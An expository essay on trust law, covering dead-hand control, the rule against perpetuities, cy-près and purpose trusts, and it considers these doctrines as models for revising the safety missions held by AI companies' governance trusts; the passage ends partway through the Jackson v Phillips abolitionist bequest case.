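# Cy-près and the rule against perpetuities as models for revising AI governance trusts

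## Trusts, lasting purposes and the objection to dead-hand control

Trust law lets people tie property to a purpose so that it stays tied after they give it up or die. Lawyers call this power of past owners dead-hand control. The phrase translates *mortmain*, which, according to Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019), lawyers applied to land held by a corporation, because nobody could then sell it. In England and the United States, two doctrines limit this power. The rule against perpetuities sets a time limit on some private arrangements, and cy-près lets a court replace a failed charitable purpose with one close to the original.

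Some AI developers now use a trust or a nonprofit to hold themselves to a safety mission. This raises an old problem, because the people who write the mission cannot know what the world will be like when someone has to apply it.

### One gift, three kinds of trust

Suppose Ana gives her friend Ben $50,000 to pay for the schooling of her granddaughter, Clara. Ana is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and writes its terms. Ben is the trustee. He holds the money in an account in his name and decides how to invest and spend it, but he must use it for Clara. Clara is the beneficiary, and she can enforce the trust. If Ben buys himself a car with the money, Clara can sue him, and a court can make him repay it or replace him as trustee. Ana usually cannot sue, and she has no further say unless she kept some power for herself in the terms.

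Now suppose Ana gives the same sum for scholarships for nursing students in her county. No particular student has a claim to the money, yet the trust is valid because it is charitable, meaning that the law recognises its purpose as benefiting the public. Since the 1890s, English judges have grouped such purposes into the relief of poverty, education, religion, and a loose category of other purposes useful to the community. A public official enforces the trust in place of a beneficiary. In England and in each American state, this is the attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, who can take Ben to court on the public's behalf if he neglects the scholarships.

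Or suppose that Ana wants the $50,000 to keep the village bakery making bread in the old way, whoever owns it. This is a noncharitable purpose trust ("purpose trust" for short), and it has no beneficiaries to enforce it. If Ben lets the bakery switch to frozen dough, neither the villagers nor the attorney general can sue, because the villagers have no rights under the trust and the trust is not a charity.

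### Why judges refused most purpose trusts and let charities last

For a long time, a trust with that gap failed. Under the beneficiary principle, a private trust needs somebody with the right to enforce it. The classic authority is *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), where a woman left money to a bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved. Sir William Grant held that benevolence was wider than charity, so the attorney general could not enforce the gift, and that a non-charitable trust needed somebody for whom a court could order performance. There was nobody, so the money went to the woman's relatives. Grant reasoned that if no one can hold a trustee to a duty, the trustee may do as he likes, and the court would in effect be approving a gift to the trustee.

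A later case, *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), is much closer to present arrangements. The Astor family had put nearly all the shares of the company that published *The Observer*, a London newspaper, into a trust for purposes that were public-spirited but not legally charitable, including good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. The judge struck the trust down, partly because nobody could enforce it and partly because its purposes were too vague for a court to supervise. Judges did allow a few small exceptions in other cases, such as money for the care of a pet or a grave, if the trustee was willing and the arrangement did not last indefinitely. Legislatures in several places, including Delaware, have since met the main objection, the lack of enforcement, by allowing purpose trusts with an enforcer, who has the legal right to make the trustees follow the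 terms.

Charitable trusts are exempt from the beneficiary principle, and they can also last indefinitely, which private family trusts cannot. *The Clinch of the Dead Hand*, an old law-journal article, describes a testator named Hacker who required that his property remain "the Hacker estate forever". The courts held the will invalid. Had he left the property to a hospital, the hospital could have kept it forever. Part of the justification is that the public benefits from charitable trusts. Another part is that an attorney general's office can keep enforcing a trust long after a family might have died out or lost interest, although it cannot closely watch the thousands of charities it oversees.

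Permanence would still be hard to defend if courts could never revise a charity's purpose. Cy-près gave them that power, but for much of its history they used it sparingly. According to *The British Charity Commission*, a history of the officials who supervised English charities, the Victorian commissioners wanted a looser law because the existing one generally forbade diverting funds from the founder's stated objects while strict compliance was still practicable. A court could therefore be unable to redirect a nearly useless charity if its trustees could still do what the founder had asked.

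### The case against the dead hand

The best-known attack on lasting foundations is Turgot's article "Foundation" in the *Encyclopédie* (1757). It covers any fund that a founder assigns in perpetuity to a chosen purpose, whether a hospital, a convent or an academic prize. Turgot, then a young official and later Louis XVI's finance minister, wanted to discourage new foundations and to strip the old ones of what he called superstitious respect.

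His opening charge was that founders, even well-meaning ones, cannot foresee the consequences of what they do. They treat a visible effect and leave its cause alone, or make the cause worse. Asylums for repentant women admitted only those who could prove they had led a debauched life. The rule was meant to prevent abuse of the fund, but he thought it only showed how little such houses could do about the causes of the trouble. He also held that free alms in Spain and parts of Italy had multiplied the poor by rewarding idleness. He offered little evidence for this beyond travellers' observations, and it is the weakest part of the article.

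Turgot also argued that foundations decay. A founder's zeal does not pass to the people he pays to carry on his work; Turgot described hospital attendants so used to suffering that patients' groans no longer interrupted their gossip. Inspectors would not solve the problem, because they would become as idle as the staff or take a share of the profits, and then somebody would have to inspect them. Money also loses value. A founder who had once given a pound, then twelve ounces of silver, had in effect left his successors a coin worth less than a seventy-third of that. A hospital whose income shrank in this way would stay open, but it would cut sickbeds and keep its chaplains.

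Turgot thought that even a foundation that was useful at the start, and whose managers stayed honest and income stayed sound, would become a problem because it would stay the same while needs changed. Europe still had many leper hospitals although leprosy had almost vanished, and foundations dating from the crusades had outlived them. One English example was an endowed annual sermon against witchcraft at Warboys in Huntingdonshire, which continued after witchcraft had ceased to be a crime. Such foundations survive because some people live off them, the formalities of closing them are slow, and the public takes a long time to notice that they are useless. Meanwhile, people who had no part in the founder's decision lose the land and capital that the foundation keeps out of circulation, and have to support those it maintains in idleness.

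In place of foundations, Turgot proposed that citizens raise subscriptions for particular needs, as the people of Bayeux had done to end begging in their town, and stop paying when the need passed. He argued that the government could redirect the funds of existing foundations to new objects or abolish the foundations outright. "No work of man is made for immortality," he concluded. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* (2020), a study of the article, identifies public utility as the only criterion by which he judged foundations. His reliance on that criterion is also where he is most open to attack, because he showed at length that founders are short-sighted and that officials grow lazy, then gave other officials an unlimited power of revision without asking whether they would have more foresight.

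John Stuart Mill addressed dead-hand control in *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), while British politicians were fighting over the endowments of the church and the old town corporations. In May 1834 two ministers left the government over a proposal to move Irish Church revenues to secular uses, according to an editorial note in Mill's *Newspaper Writings*. Mill began by asking who owns an endowment. The founder is dead, and the clergy or aldermen who administer the fund only hold it in trust. He concluded that the state robs nobody when it redirects the money, provided that it protects the people who already depend on it for their living. He thought that founders should be obeyed for about as long as a person can reasonably see ahead. Obeying them for longer, he argued, turns the opinion a man held on the day he signed his will into a law for centuries, when he might have changed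 his mind within the week.

This put some strain on his wider theory. In Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, property is a right to "the exclusive disposal" of what people have produced, or have received by gift or fair agreement. That right would seem to include leaving property on conditions. Mill accepted such conditions for ordinary bequests but objected when a testator tried to lay down a line of heirs for ever. In the essay "Endowments" (1869), now in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, he defended endowments as a source of variety that neither the market nor the state would supply. His position lets founders experiment and lets later generations end the experiment after a protected period, whose length is open to debate.

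Arthur Hobhouse was a barrister who had served as a Charity Commissioner. *The Dead Hand* (1880) collects his addresses on the subject, including one on adjusting endowments "to the needs of the times". He objected mainly to the law's indifference to who the benefactor was, and less to the errors of great benefactors. Higgins's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* reproduces a passage in which Hobhouse wrote that England had "committed a vast power to fortuitous and irresponsible hands" and asked what anyone could expect of the ordinary complacent testator when even the plans of the noblest became outdated. *The Spectator*'s reviewer that year thought he put the case a little too strongly but was glad to see somebody put it.

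Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a law that lets citizens leave a perpetual vote in their wills. Hardly anyone would accept it, because the dead bear none of the consequences and cannot learn anything new. Lam sees no reason to treat their economic power differently, and he argues that whatever people seem to owe the dead is really based on the interests of the living. A defender of charitable trusts could answer that a dead person's vote takes influence away from the living, whereas a gift adds to what they have. This is only partly right, since most of the money would have existed anyway, in the hands of heirs or the treasury. Lam also notes that the founder of a business cannot bind it after death, for instance by forbidding it ever to trade in Japan, and he thinks this is sensible because markets change. A trust with the power to choose a company's directors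 partly avoids this restriction.

### What durable terms are for

The usual reply is that people give because they expect others to respect their terms. If those terms are weakened, people will give less, or give only to causes that need no trust. *The Spectator* argued that the Reformation disproved this, since it began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones. English donors did put more than four-fifths of their charitable giving between 1480 and 1660 into endowments. But they had many other reasons to give, and one episode cannot show how much more they would have given had they felt sure of their terms. A sweeping confiscation that everyone considers exceptional may also deter donors less than a standing power to revise any gift at any time.

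A narrower reply is to accept revision but limit it. *The Spectator* returned to the question in 1894 and agreed that trustees must often change the method of an old charity. But it objected to changing a charity's whole character while similar purposes still needed money, and said it would be "sheer robbery" to spend funds left for masses on technical education. It proposed asking what the testator would favour if he were making his will today. It admitted that guessing a dead man's opinion on a current topic is very hard. This difficulty matters because whoever does the guessing gains much of the founder's power.

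The other reply is that founders die and control passes to trustees and managers with incentives of their own, as the Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* puts it. The institute campaigns for free markets, and its particular complaint is that institutions move to the left. A contributor to *Philanthropy Daily* who wrote a book on donor intent says that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the Pew Charitable Trusts show no sign of returning to their founders' ideals. Both sources are partisan, and their accounts describe drift without showing that tighter terms would have prevented it. Turgot would have agreed with them about the drift, but he took it as a reason to abolish foundations, while they take it as a reason to bind trustees more tightly. Drift is also a problem for anyone who wants a purpose to be open to revision, because the trustees who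 have drifted are often the ones who will ask for the change.

### Safety missions as lasting purposes

The AI companies add a corporate layer to these arrangements. Directors of an ordinary company run it for its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a Delaware PBC. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from the company's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and that it warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason. The duty is weaker than it sounds because Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how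 directors strike the balance, so the public, like the villagers in the bakery example, cannot enforce it.

Both leading examples therefore place another body above the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a Delaware purpose trust, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT.

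Most of the people who wrote these missions are still at work, unlike the dead founders Turgot wrote about, and some may one day want to be free of their own terms. They cannot foresee the future any better than those founders could, and their mistakes could harm far more people than an empty leper hospital did. A mission that nobody can change may end up requiring the wrong things of a technology its drafters did not foresee. If the company can change it whenever it becomes expensive, it protects no one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic's filing on the wish to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and every founder in this history would have benefited from some too. The remaining question is who may change a safety mission, when, and how far.

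## How the rule against perpetuities limits control over time

Lawyers trace the rule against perpetuities to the Duke of Norfolk's Case, which Lord Chancellor Nottingham decided in 1682. The case arose from a family settlement of March 1647. The Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapable and unlikely to have sons, so the earldom would probably pass to the next brother, Henry. According to Linguistic DNA's *The Case of the Duke of Norfolk*, a transcript of a statement of the case for the House of Lords, the earl gave trustees the barony of Greystoke for 200 years and told them to pay the rents to Henry, but to pay them to a younger brother, Charles, if Henry inherited the earldom. Thomas died without a son in 1677, Henry inherited the title and kept the rents, and Charles sued him. *The Arguments of the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*, printed in London in 1685, opens with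 Charles's claim to the 200-year term.

Henry's side argued that the shift to Charles was a perpetuity, the name judges gave to settlements that tied up land for too long. Nottingham disagreed because it would be clear by the time Thomas died whether the earldom had gone to Henry, so the uncertainty could not last beyond the lifetime of one living man. Nottingham's successor reversed the decree, but the House of Lords restored it in 1685.

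When critics asked where he would stop if he allowed this settlement, Nottingham answered that he would stop wherever a visible inconvenience appeared. This left the limit to each judge's sense of the case. Over the next century and a half, judges replaced this discretion with a fixed limit of a lifetime plus the 21 years a child needed to come of age. As Simes (1953) points out in *Is the Rule Against Perpetuities Doomed?*, they also extended the rule from unbreakable settlements of land to money, shares and interests in trusts.

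### What has to be certain, and when

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, stated the rule in a sentence that lawyers still quote. In plain words, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain from the start to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created.

An interest vests when an identifiable person holds it and it depends on no condition except the end of someone else's earlier interest. If Ana leaves her house to Ben for his life and then to Clara, Clara's interest vests when Ana dies, although Clara cannot move in until Ben dies. If Ana adds the condition that Clara must have qualified as a nurse, Clara's interest is contingent until she qualifies.

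A gift to people not yet born can satisfy the rule. For example, Ana dies in 2030 and leaves a fund that pays its income to Clara, who is then five, for life. When Clara dies, the trustee must divide the capital among her children. None of them exists in 2030, but the gift is valid because all of them will be identifiable by the time Clara dies. If she dies in 2112, aged 87, the capital will reach people Ana never met, 82 years after Ana's death. Clara is the "life in being", and the gift does not need the further 21 years that the rule allows.

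*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) uses a standard classroom case, the unborn widow, to illustrate a gift that fails. With dates added, Tom dies in 2000 and leaves a fund to his son Hugh for life, then to Hugh's widow for life, then to whichever of Hugh's descendants are alive at her death. Hugh is 40 and married to Wendy, but she might die or leave him, and in 2035 he might marry a woman born in 2005, after Tom's death. If Hugh died in 2040, and Wendy and all of Hugh's children who were alive in 2000 were dead by 2045, the permitted period would end in 2066. The second wife might live until 2095, and nobody would know until then which descendants were to share the fund. Because this could happen, the gift to the descendants fails.

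This sequence is unlikely, but under the traditional rule the mere possibility makes the last gift void from 2000, even if Hugh stays married to Wendy all his life. Hugh and his widow keep their interests, and the capital then goes back to Tom's estate, whose heirs may be some of the same people.

### Why the rule does not cap the length of a trust

The rule limits how long interests in a trust can remain uncertain. It does not require the trust to end within a lifetime and 21 years, as people often think, and a trust whose interests have all vested can last much longer. If Ana had told her trustee to hold the shares of Clara's children until 2200, and to pay the income to the children and whoever inherited their shares, the rule would not void the gift, because every share would have vested by Clara's death.

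The rule limits duration indirectly. As Sitkoff and Schanzenbach explain, once the perpetuities period ends, everyone with a claim to the property is identifiable, and together they can end the trust whatever the settlor wanted. In Ana's case, the owners of the shares could agree to do so from 2133. The rule lets living people end the trust but doesn't require them to.

Careful drafters usually add a saving clause, which ends the trust just in time if a gift would otherwise break the rule. They can also make the period long by choosing the people whose lives measure it. A common academic example is a settlor who chooses a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families, which would give about a century. English lawyers used the descendants of Queen Victoria or a later monarch, since genealogists keep good track of them.

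The rule is usually justified on the grounds that it keeps property on the market and limits dead-hand control. The first justification has lost most of its force, since a modern trustee can normally sell trust property and reinvest the money. The second, like Mill's case against perpetual endowments, rests on the limits of foresight. In an 1871 lecture, Hobhouse said he would trust a settlor's judgement about people and events the settlor could see, but beyond them "the wisest judgment is constantly baffled by the course of events". The law professor Jonathan Macey has objected that settlors know they cannot foresee everything and will allow for that in their terms. Some do, by giving trustees or descendants discretion, but the objection is weaker for settlors who are sure of themselves.

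The rule also serves its purpose imperfectly. It does not apply to a vested interest that nobody can enjoy for eighty years, although such an interest may tie up property just as badly as a contingent one. Yet it can void a harmless gift to a widow's descendants because of a possible marriage that never takes place.

### Waiting to see what happens

Critics of the traditional test argued that judges were destroying sensible gifts over absurd possibilities, such as the textbook examples of a woman bearing a child in her eighties or a war that never ends. From the 1950s Barton Leach of Harvard campaigned against what he called the "slaughter of the innocents". Some American states passed statutes to deal with particular absurdities, and some let courts rewrite a faulty gift. Others adopted wait-and-see, under which a court strikes a gift down only if it has actually failed to vest by the end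 of the allowed period. Lewis Simes of Michigan led the opposition to wait-and-see. One drawback is that a family may not know for decades whether a gift is valid.

The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities of 1986, a model law for the states, combined these ideas. A gift is valid if it passes the old test or if it actually vests within 90 years. If it does neither, a court can rewrite it to come as close as possible to the giver's plan. The drafters chose 90 years to approximate the old period. They estimated that the youngest person who counts is typically about six and has some 69 years left to live, then added the old rule's 21 years. By 2005 about half the states had some version of the statute. Under it, Tom's gift takes effect if Hugh stays with Wendy and she dies in 2050. If the second wife lives until 2095, the 90 years run out in 2090 and a court rewrites the gift.

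Jesse Dukeminier, who wanted to keep measuring the period by lives, argued against the 90-year period in a law review debate with its principal drafter, Lawrence Waggoner. Dukeminier predicted that lawyers would treat the 90 years as an allowance to use up and that the flat period would eventually end the rule. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach tested part of this prediction and found no consistent sign that adopting the 90-year statute drew trust money to a state. They acknowledge that the test was imperfect, because settlors who wanted a very long trust could by then create a perpetual one elsewhere.

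England went further and stopped using lives to measure the period for new trusts. The Ministry of Justice (2009), in its explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, traces the reform to a 1998 Law Commission report. Section 5 of the Act, in force since 6 April 2010, sets the period at "125 years (and no other period)", even if the trust document specifies a different one. According to a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, wait-and-see applies to the new period, and trusts that took effect earlier mostly stay under the old law. In an English trust made after that date, Tom's gift would work even if the second wife lived until 2095, and no court would need to change it.

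### Charities and purpose trusts

Most charitable gifts satisfy the rule without any exemption. When Ana funds her nursing scholarships, the fund belongs to charity at once, so no question about who will own it remains open, however long it lasts. Charities are exempt from a separate objection that property should not be tied to a purpose forever.

The rule still applies to a charitable gift that may start late. If Ana left her house to Ben's family, and then to the county hospital whenever the family died out, the hospital's interest would be void under the traditional rule because it might not begin for centuries. Judges made an exception for gifts that pass from one charity to another. Ana could leave money to the hospital on the condition that it pass to a nursing college if the hospital ever closed, and the transfer would be valid even in 2530, because the money would always have been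 committed to charity. If she had named Ben's descendants instead of the college, their interest would be void.

Noncharitable purpose trusts do not fit the rule. Ana's fund for the village bakery, for example, has no beneficiaries in whom an interest could vest. Judges therefore limited the duration of such trusts directly. The few they tolerated, for pets and graves, could last no longer than a life in being plus 21 years, which in practice often meant 21 years. Parliament left this limit in place in 2009, so the 125-year period would not apply to Ana's fund.

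The Uniform Trust Code, another model law for the American states, states the limit as a fixed number of years. In the Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, which follows the code, a purpose trust "may not be enforced for more than 21 years". The Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* adds that a trust that still exists after 21 years terminates. The property then goes where the trust document directs or, if it gives no direction, to the settlor if still living, with further rules for settlors who have died. Minnesota's sentence leaves it less clear what a trustee willing to continue may do after 21 years. The corresponding paragraph of the Maine Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* does not include the 21-year limit.

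A 21-year limit is long enough for most pet trusts, but a trust that must end by then can hardly promise a company permanent independence. Some owners want to leave a business to a trust so that the people who run it will not profit directly from higher earnings and will therefore think about its long-term health. The Oregon State Bar (2025) treats the restrictions in the uniform section as a problem for such businesses in its description of a separate law for "stewardship trusts" that Oregon passed in 2019.

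### How American states gave up the rule

Since the 1980s many American states have abandoned the rule for trusts because of federal tax law. The federal estate tax falls on property that people own when they die. A family could once avoid it for generations by giving each generation only a life interest, which ends at death and leaves nothing to tax. Congress closed this gap in 1986 with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but let each person put a set sum into trust free of the tax, $1 million at first and $1.5 million by 2004. Congress put no end date on the exemption and relied on state perpetuities law to supply one, so trusts in states without the rule could stay exempt forever.

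Richard Nenno, who wrote a book on Delaware trusts, calculated how much a trust could gain by avoiding transfer tax. At 5 per cent growth a year after income tax, $1 million left alone for a century becomes about $131 million. If transfer tax is due every 25 years, it becomes about $10 million. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt his assumptions, and few families would leave such a fund untouched for a hundred years, but the calculation understandably appealed to clients.

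Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had abolished the rule before 1986 for other reasons. Delaware was the first to act after the tax. In 1995 its General Assembly passed *An Act to Amend Chapter 5, Title 25, Delaware Code*, which freed personal property in trusts (broadly, everything except land) from the state's time limit. The bill's synopsis cited the three earlier states' competitive advantage in attracting trust money. Eight more states followed between 1997 and 2000, and nine others by late 2005. Some kept a limit in name only, of 360 years in Florida and 1,000 in Utah and Wyoming. Banks pressed for the change, and the law professor Joel Dobris summed up the politics as "When the bankers want something, they get it." State legislatures hardly debated whether the rule was worth keeping.

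Twenty-eight states allow perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts, according to an undated article in The Nation, *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free*. Some of these trusts may be less secure than their owners think. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, whose writers include a co-author of the 2005 study, nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", and five of those states have statutes that purport to allow such trusts.

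The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* now exempts personal property held in trust from the rule against perpetuities and similar rules, including the old limit on how long purpose trusts could last. Land that a trust owns directly can stay in the trust for only 110 years, with exceptions that include charitable trusts. Shares count as personal property even if the company owns land. A Delaware purpose trust over company shares can therefore last for ever, and any end date for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to come from its own terms.

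### How much money moved

Before 2005 the evidence that trust money was moving to states with these laws consisted of complaints from New York bankers and advertisements for South Dakota. Trusts are private and nobody registers them, so Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and other regulated institutions file with federal authorities, which give the number and value of the trusts they manage. They compiled the totals for each state from 1985 to 2003. These include private and charitable trusts but exclude commercial trusts and employee benefit plans.

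They used differences-in-differences, which compares the change in trust assets in a state after it abolished the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it. This removes fixed differences between states, such as New York's size, and shocks common to all of them, such as a stock-market fall. They also controlled for population, income and other changes in trust law.

On average, abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or roughly 20 per cent, and the average account by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule within the period, for a total increase of roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all trust assets reported for 2003. Among these states, only those that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere saw a measurable gain, as one would expect if wealthy people were shopping for the best tax treatment.

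The $100 billion figure is rough. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $11 billion to $200 billion, and when the authors allowed each state its own growth trend, the average gain fell to about $4 billion. They could not tell new trusts from old ones that had moved. Bank mergers may also have shifted some assets on paper, although the authors checked for this and excluded the worst case. They think the total is probably too low, because many trustees do not report to federal regulators. It could also be too high, because money that left New York for Delaware both raised Delaware's total and lowered the total to which the method compares it. It is safer to conclude that a large amount of money moved than to rely on the exact sum.

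These results do not prove that rich people want to rule their descendants for ever. In a second paper, *Perpetuities or Taxes*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006) looked at the years before the 1986 tax and found that abolishing the rule had brought a state no extra trust business. If settlors had wanted perpetual control for its own sake, some of them should have gone to Idaho or Wisconsin before the tax. The typical tax-driven trust also gives each generation a power to decide which descendants receive the property and on what terms, so perpetual trusts of this sort are poor evidence that people want purposes nobody can alter.

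### A limit fixed in advance

A judge can apply the rule by checking the terms of the gift against dates of birth and death, without deciding whether Hugh's descendants deserve the money or whether Tom's plan still makes sense. Even when a court rewrites a gift under the uniform statute, it does so because time has run out, and it tries to follow the giver's plan. The 21-year limit on purpose trusts also depends on time, so Ana's bakery fund would end on the same day whether the bakery was thriving or had been shut for a decade.

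Because the date takes no account of a purpose's merits, trustees who have drifted from the purpose cannot bring the date forward by calling it obsolete, and neither can an official who wants the money for something else. Nobody has to guess what a dead founder would want today. The drawback is that a purpose that is still needed ends along with the useless ones, and the limit does not end a harmful one early.

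Legislators can also undo a fixed limit. Gray called the rule a "peremptory command of law" and said its object was to defeat the settlor's intention. In several American states it is now a default that a settlor can opt out of in the trust document.

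## How a court revises a charitable purpose

A court applies cy-près only when somebody shows that a charitable purpose has failed, not on a set date. One old English case concerned the kind of foundation Turgot complained about, a hospital for forty lepers founded by Elizabeth I. Leprosy had since almost died out in England, and only three inmates remained. Lord Eldon ruled that neither the founder's heirs nor the Crown could take the land free of the charity. He approved a plan to spend the income on a general infirmary, which had to give preference to any lepers who applied. Justice Horace Gray of Massachusetts recounted the case in his 1867 opinion in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (Justia).

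### Who applies, and what must have gone wrong

Suppose that Ana's fund for nursing scholarships runs into trouble. Ben, the trustee, cannot choose a new purpose himself, but he can ask for one. In England, section 61 of the *Charities Act 2011* requires trustees to take steps towards a new use when the case calls for it. Ben can apply to a court or to the Charity Commission, the regulator, and either can make a "scheme" that changes the purpose.

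In American states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, section 413 governs cy-près. One state's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Cy pres*, lets a trustee, any interested person or the attorney general apply to the court. The attorney general should be a party even when someone else starts the case. In the 1867 case, the Massachusetts court heard a full argument without him and then ordered that he join.

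Section 413, as it stands in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2023* (2023), applies if a purpose "becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". Ana's purpose would become unlawful if she had limited the scholarships to white students and the law later forbade that. It would be impossible if nobody in the county trained as a nurse any more, and impracticable if a suitable student appeared only once in ten years. It might be wasteful if the fund had grown to $50 million in a county with a dozen nursing students. Waste is a newer ground than the others and harder to apply, because Ben could go on paying the dozen students forever. The dispute over the Buck fund in California raised much the same question. Under Gray's older, stricter rule, a court could not change the donor's directions for reasons of policy or convenience as long as it could carry them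 out.

The English list, in section 62 of the *Charities Act 2011*, is longer. It covers a purpose that the trustees have achieved as far as they can, or that they cannot carry out. It also covers one that uses only part of the money, one limited to a district or class of people that no longer makes sense, and one that somebody else now provides for adequately. A court can also combine the money with other charitable funds for similar purposes if that would do more good. The widest ground is that the purpose has stopped being "a suitable and effective method of using the property". Ben could argue that the government now pays every nursing student's fees and that Ana's money adds very little, without having to show that the scholarships had become unworkable.

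Under the wider grounds, a judge must consider the spirit of the gift and the social and economic circumstances at the time of the change. In *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, Zacaroli (2022) followed an earlier Court of Appeal decision and took the spirit of a gift to mean the donor's basic intention, as distinct from the gift's exact wording and conditions. A judge can look for this intention in the trust document and in letters and other evidence from the time of the gift.

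### General charitable intent

A charitable gift can fail before it takes effect. For example, Ana might leave money in her will to a nursing college that closed a year before she died. A court would traditionally ask whether she had a general charitable intent, meaning a wider charitable aim that the college was only one way of serving. If she had, the court could send the money to another college, but otherwise the gift would fail.

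A will seldom makes clear whether the donor had a general charitable intent. Zacaroli (2020), in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, reviewed the English tests and preferred the one from *Re Woodhams* (1981), which is whether changing the plan would frustrate what the donor was trying to do. He gave less weight to *Re Spence* (1979). In that case, a woman had left half the residue of her estate to an old people's home at Hillworth Lodge in Keighley, which closed before she died. Sir Robert Megarry found no general charitable intent because she had taken care to identify one particular home, and "the specific displaces the general." He thought such an intent was much easier to find when the charity in the will had never existed, so on his reasoning a gift to a real home that later closes is more likely to fail than a gift to a home that never existed.

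English courts require general intent only if the purpose was already impossible when the gift took effect. Once the money has gone to charity without conditions, the donor's relatives cannot reclaim it, and a court can later revise the purpose without finding general intent. Gray stated the American rule more cautiously, allowing revision after a change of circumstances unless the donor had expressed an intention to limit the gift to a particular institution or method. Section 413 drops the requirement of general intent. If one of its four grounds applies, the trust does not fail and the property does not return to the settlor or the settlor's successors.

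A gift that fails normally returns to the donor or, if the donor is dead, to the heirs or whoever takes the rest of the estate. This is awkward for public appeals with many small donors. Since October 2022, section 63A of the current Act in England has allowed some of this money to go to another charitable purpose. The law treats the donors as having given up their interest when they made the gift.

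Donors can also specify what happens if the purpose fails. Under Utah's version of section 413, published in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*, if Ana wrote that the money should go to Clara's children when the scholarships ended, her instruction would prevail over the court's power to revise the purpose. The uniform text generally limits such clauses to 21 years from the creation of the trust, unless the property is to return to a settlor who is still alive. Arkansas extended the limit to 30 years, according to a table of state laws from the National Center on Philanthropy and the Law. Once the limit has passed, the money stays in charity whatever Ana wrote.

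### Choosing a substitute

Under the classic rule, the judge must choose a purpose as near as possible to the one that failed. Section 413 leaves more room, since it requires only a use consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes. In England, section 67 lists three matters for the court or the Commission to consider: the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of a purpose close to the original, and the need for the charity that receives the money to have purposes that are suitable and effective in current social and economic circumstances.

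In the old English procedure, which Massachusetts copied, the judge sent the case to an official called a master, who heard proposals from the trustees and the attorney general. The master then recommended a scheme to the judge, who approved or amended it. In a modern English case, the parties may argue for rival schemes directly before the judge.

A substitute purpose can last as long as the original would have. John Snell, who died in 1679, left land to pay for Scots to study at Oxford, on condition that they took holy orders and returned to Scotland. The established church there was then Episcopal but soon became Presbyterian, and in 1744 Lord Hardwicke approved a scheme that no longer required the scholars to be ordained. Some Scottish Episcopalians later sued to change how the charity was run, but in 1848 the House of Lords held that it must continue under the earlier decrees.

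### Changing the administration and keeping the purpose

Trustees often want to change how a trust works but not its purpose. For this they need equitable deviation, the court's power to change a trust's administrative terms. In *Re J.W. Laing Trust* (1984), a donor gave 15,000 company shares to trustees for charitable purposes and required them to distribute all the capital within ten years of his death. The judge treated the deadline as administrative because the money would go to the same charitable objects whether or not the trustees met it. The court could therefore release them from it without finding that any purpose had failed. The leper hospital case needed cy-près because Eldon changed whom the money was meant to help.

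Deviation usually has a lower threshold than cy-près. *Wyoming Statutes Title 4. Trusts § 4-10-413* (FindLaw) lets a court change administrative terms that are impracticable or wasteful or that impair the trust's administration, and requires the court to follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. An applicant therefore has good reason to describe an inconvenient term as administrative. Whether a term is administrative is not always clear, because a deadline or an investment rule may be what the donor cared about.

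Cy-près applies only to charity, and the National Center's table cites a 1976 Alabama decision for this limit. A noncharitable purpose trust such as Ana's bakery fund therefore needs some other method of change.

### Money to end slavery after slavery had ended

When Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861, he left $10,000 to trustees, including the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to spend on books, newspapers, speeches and other means of creating "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery in this country". He left another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves, and $5,000 for Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony to secure laws giving women the vote and the other civil rights that men had. His executor asked the Massachusetts court whether these gifts were valid, and some relatives said none were. The judges heard arguments in 1863 and again in November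 1865. While they were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, so they heard a third argument in March 1866 on what to do with the money.

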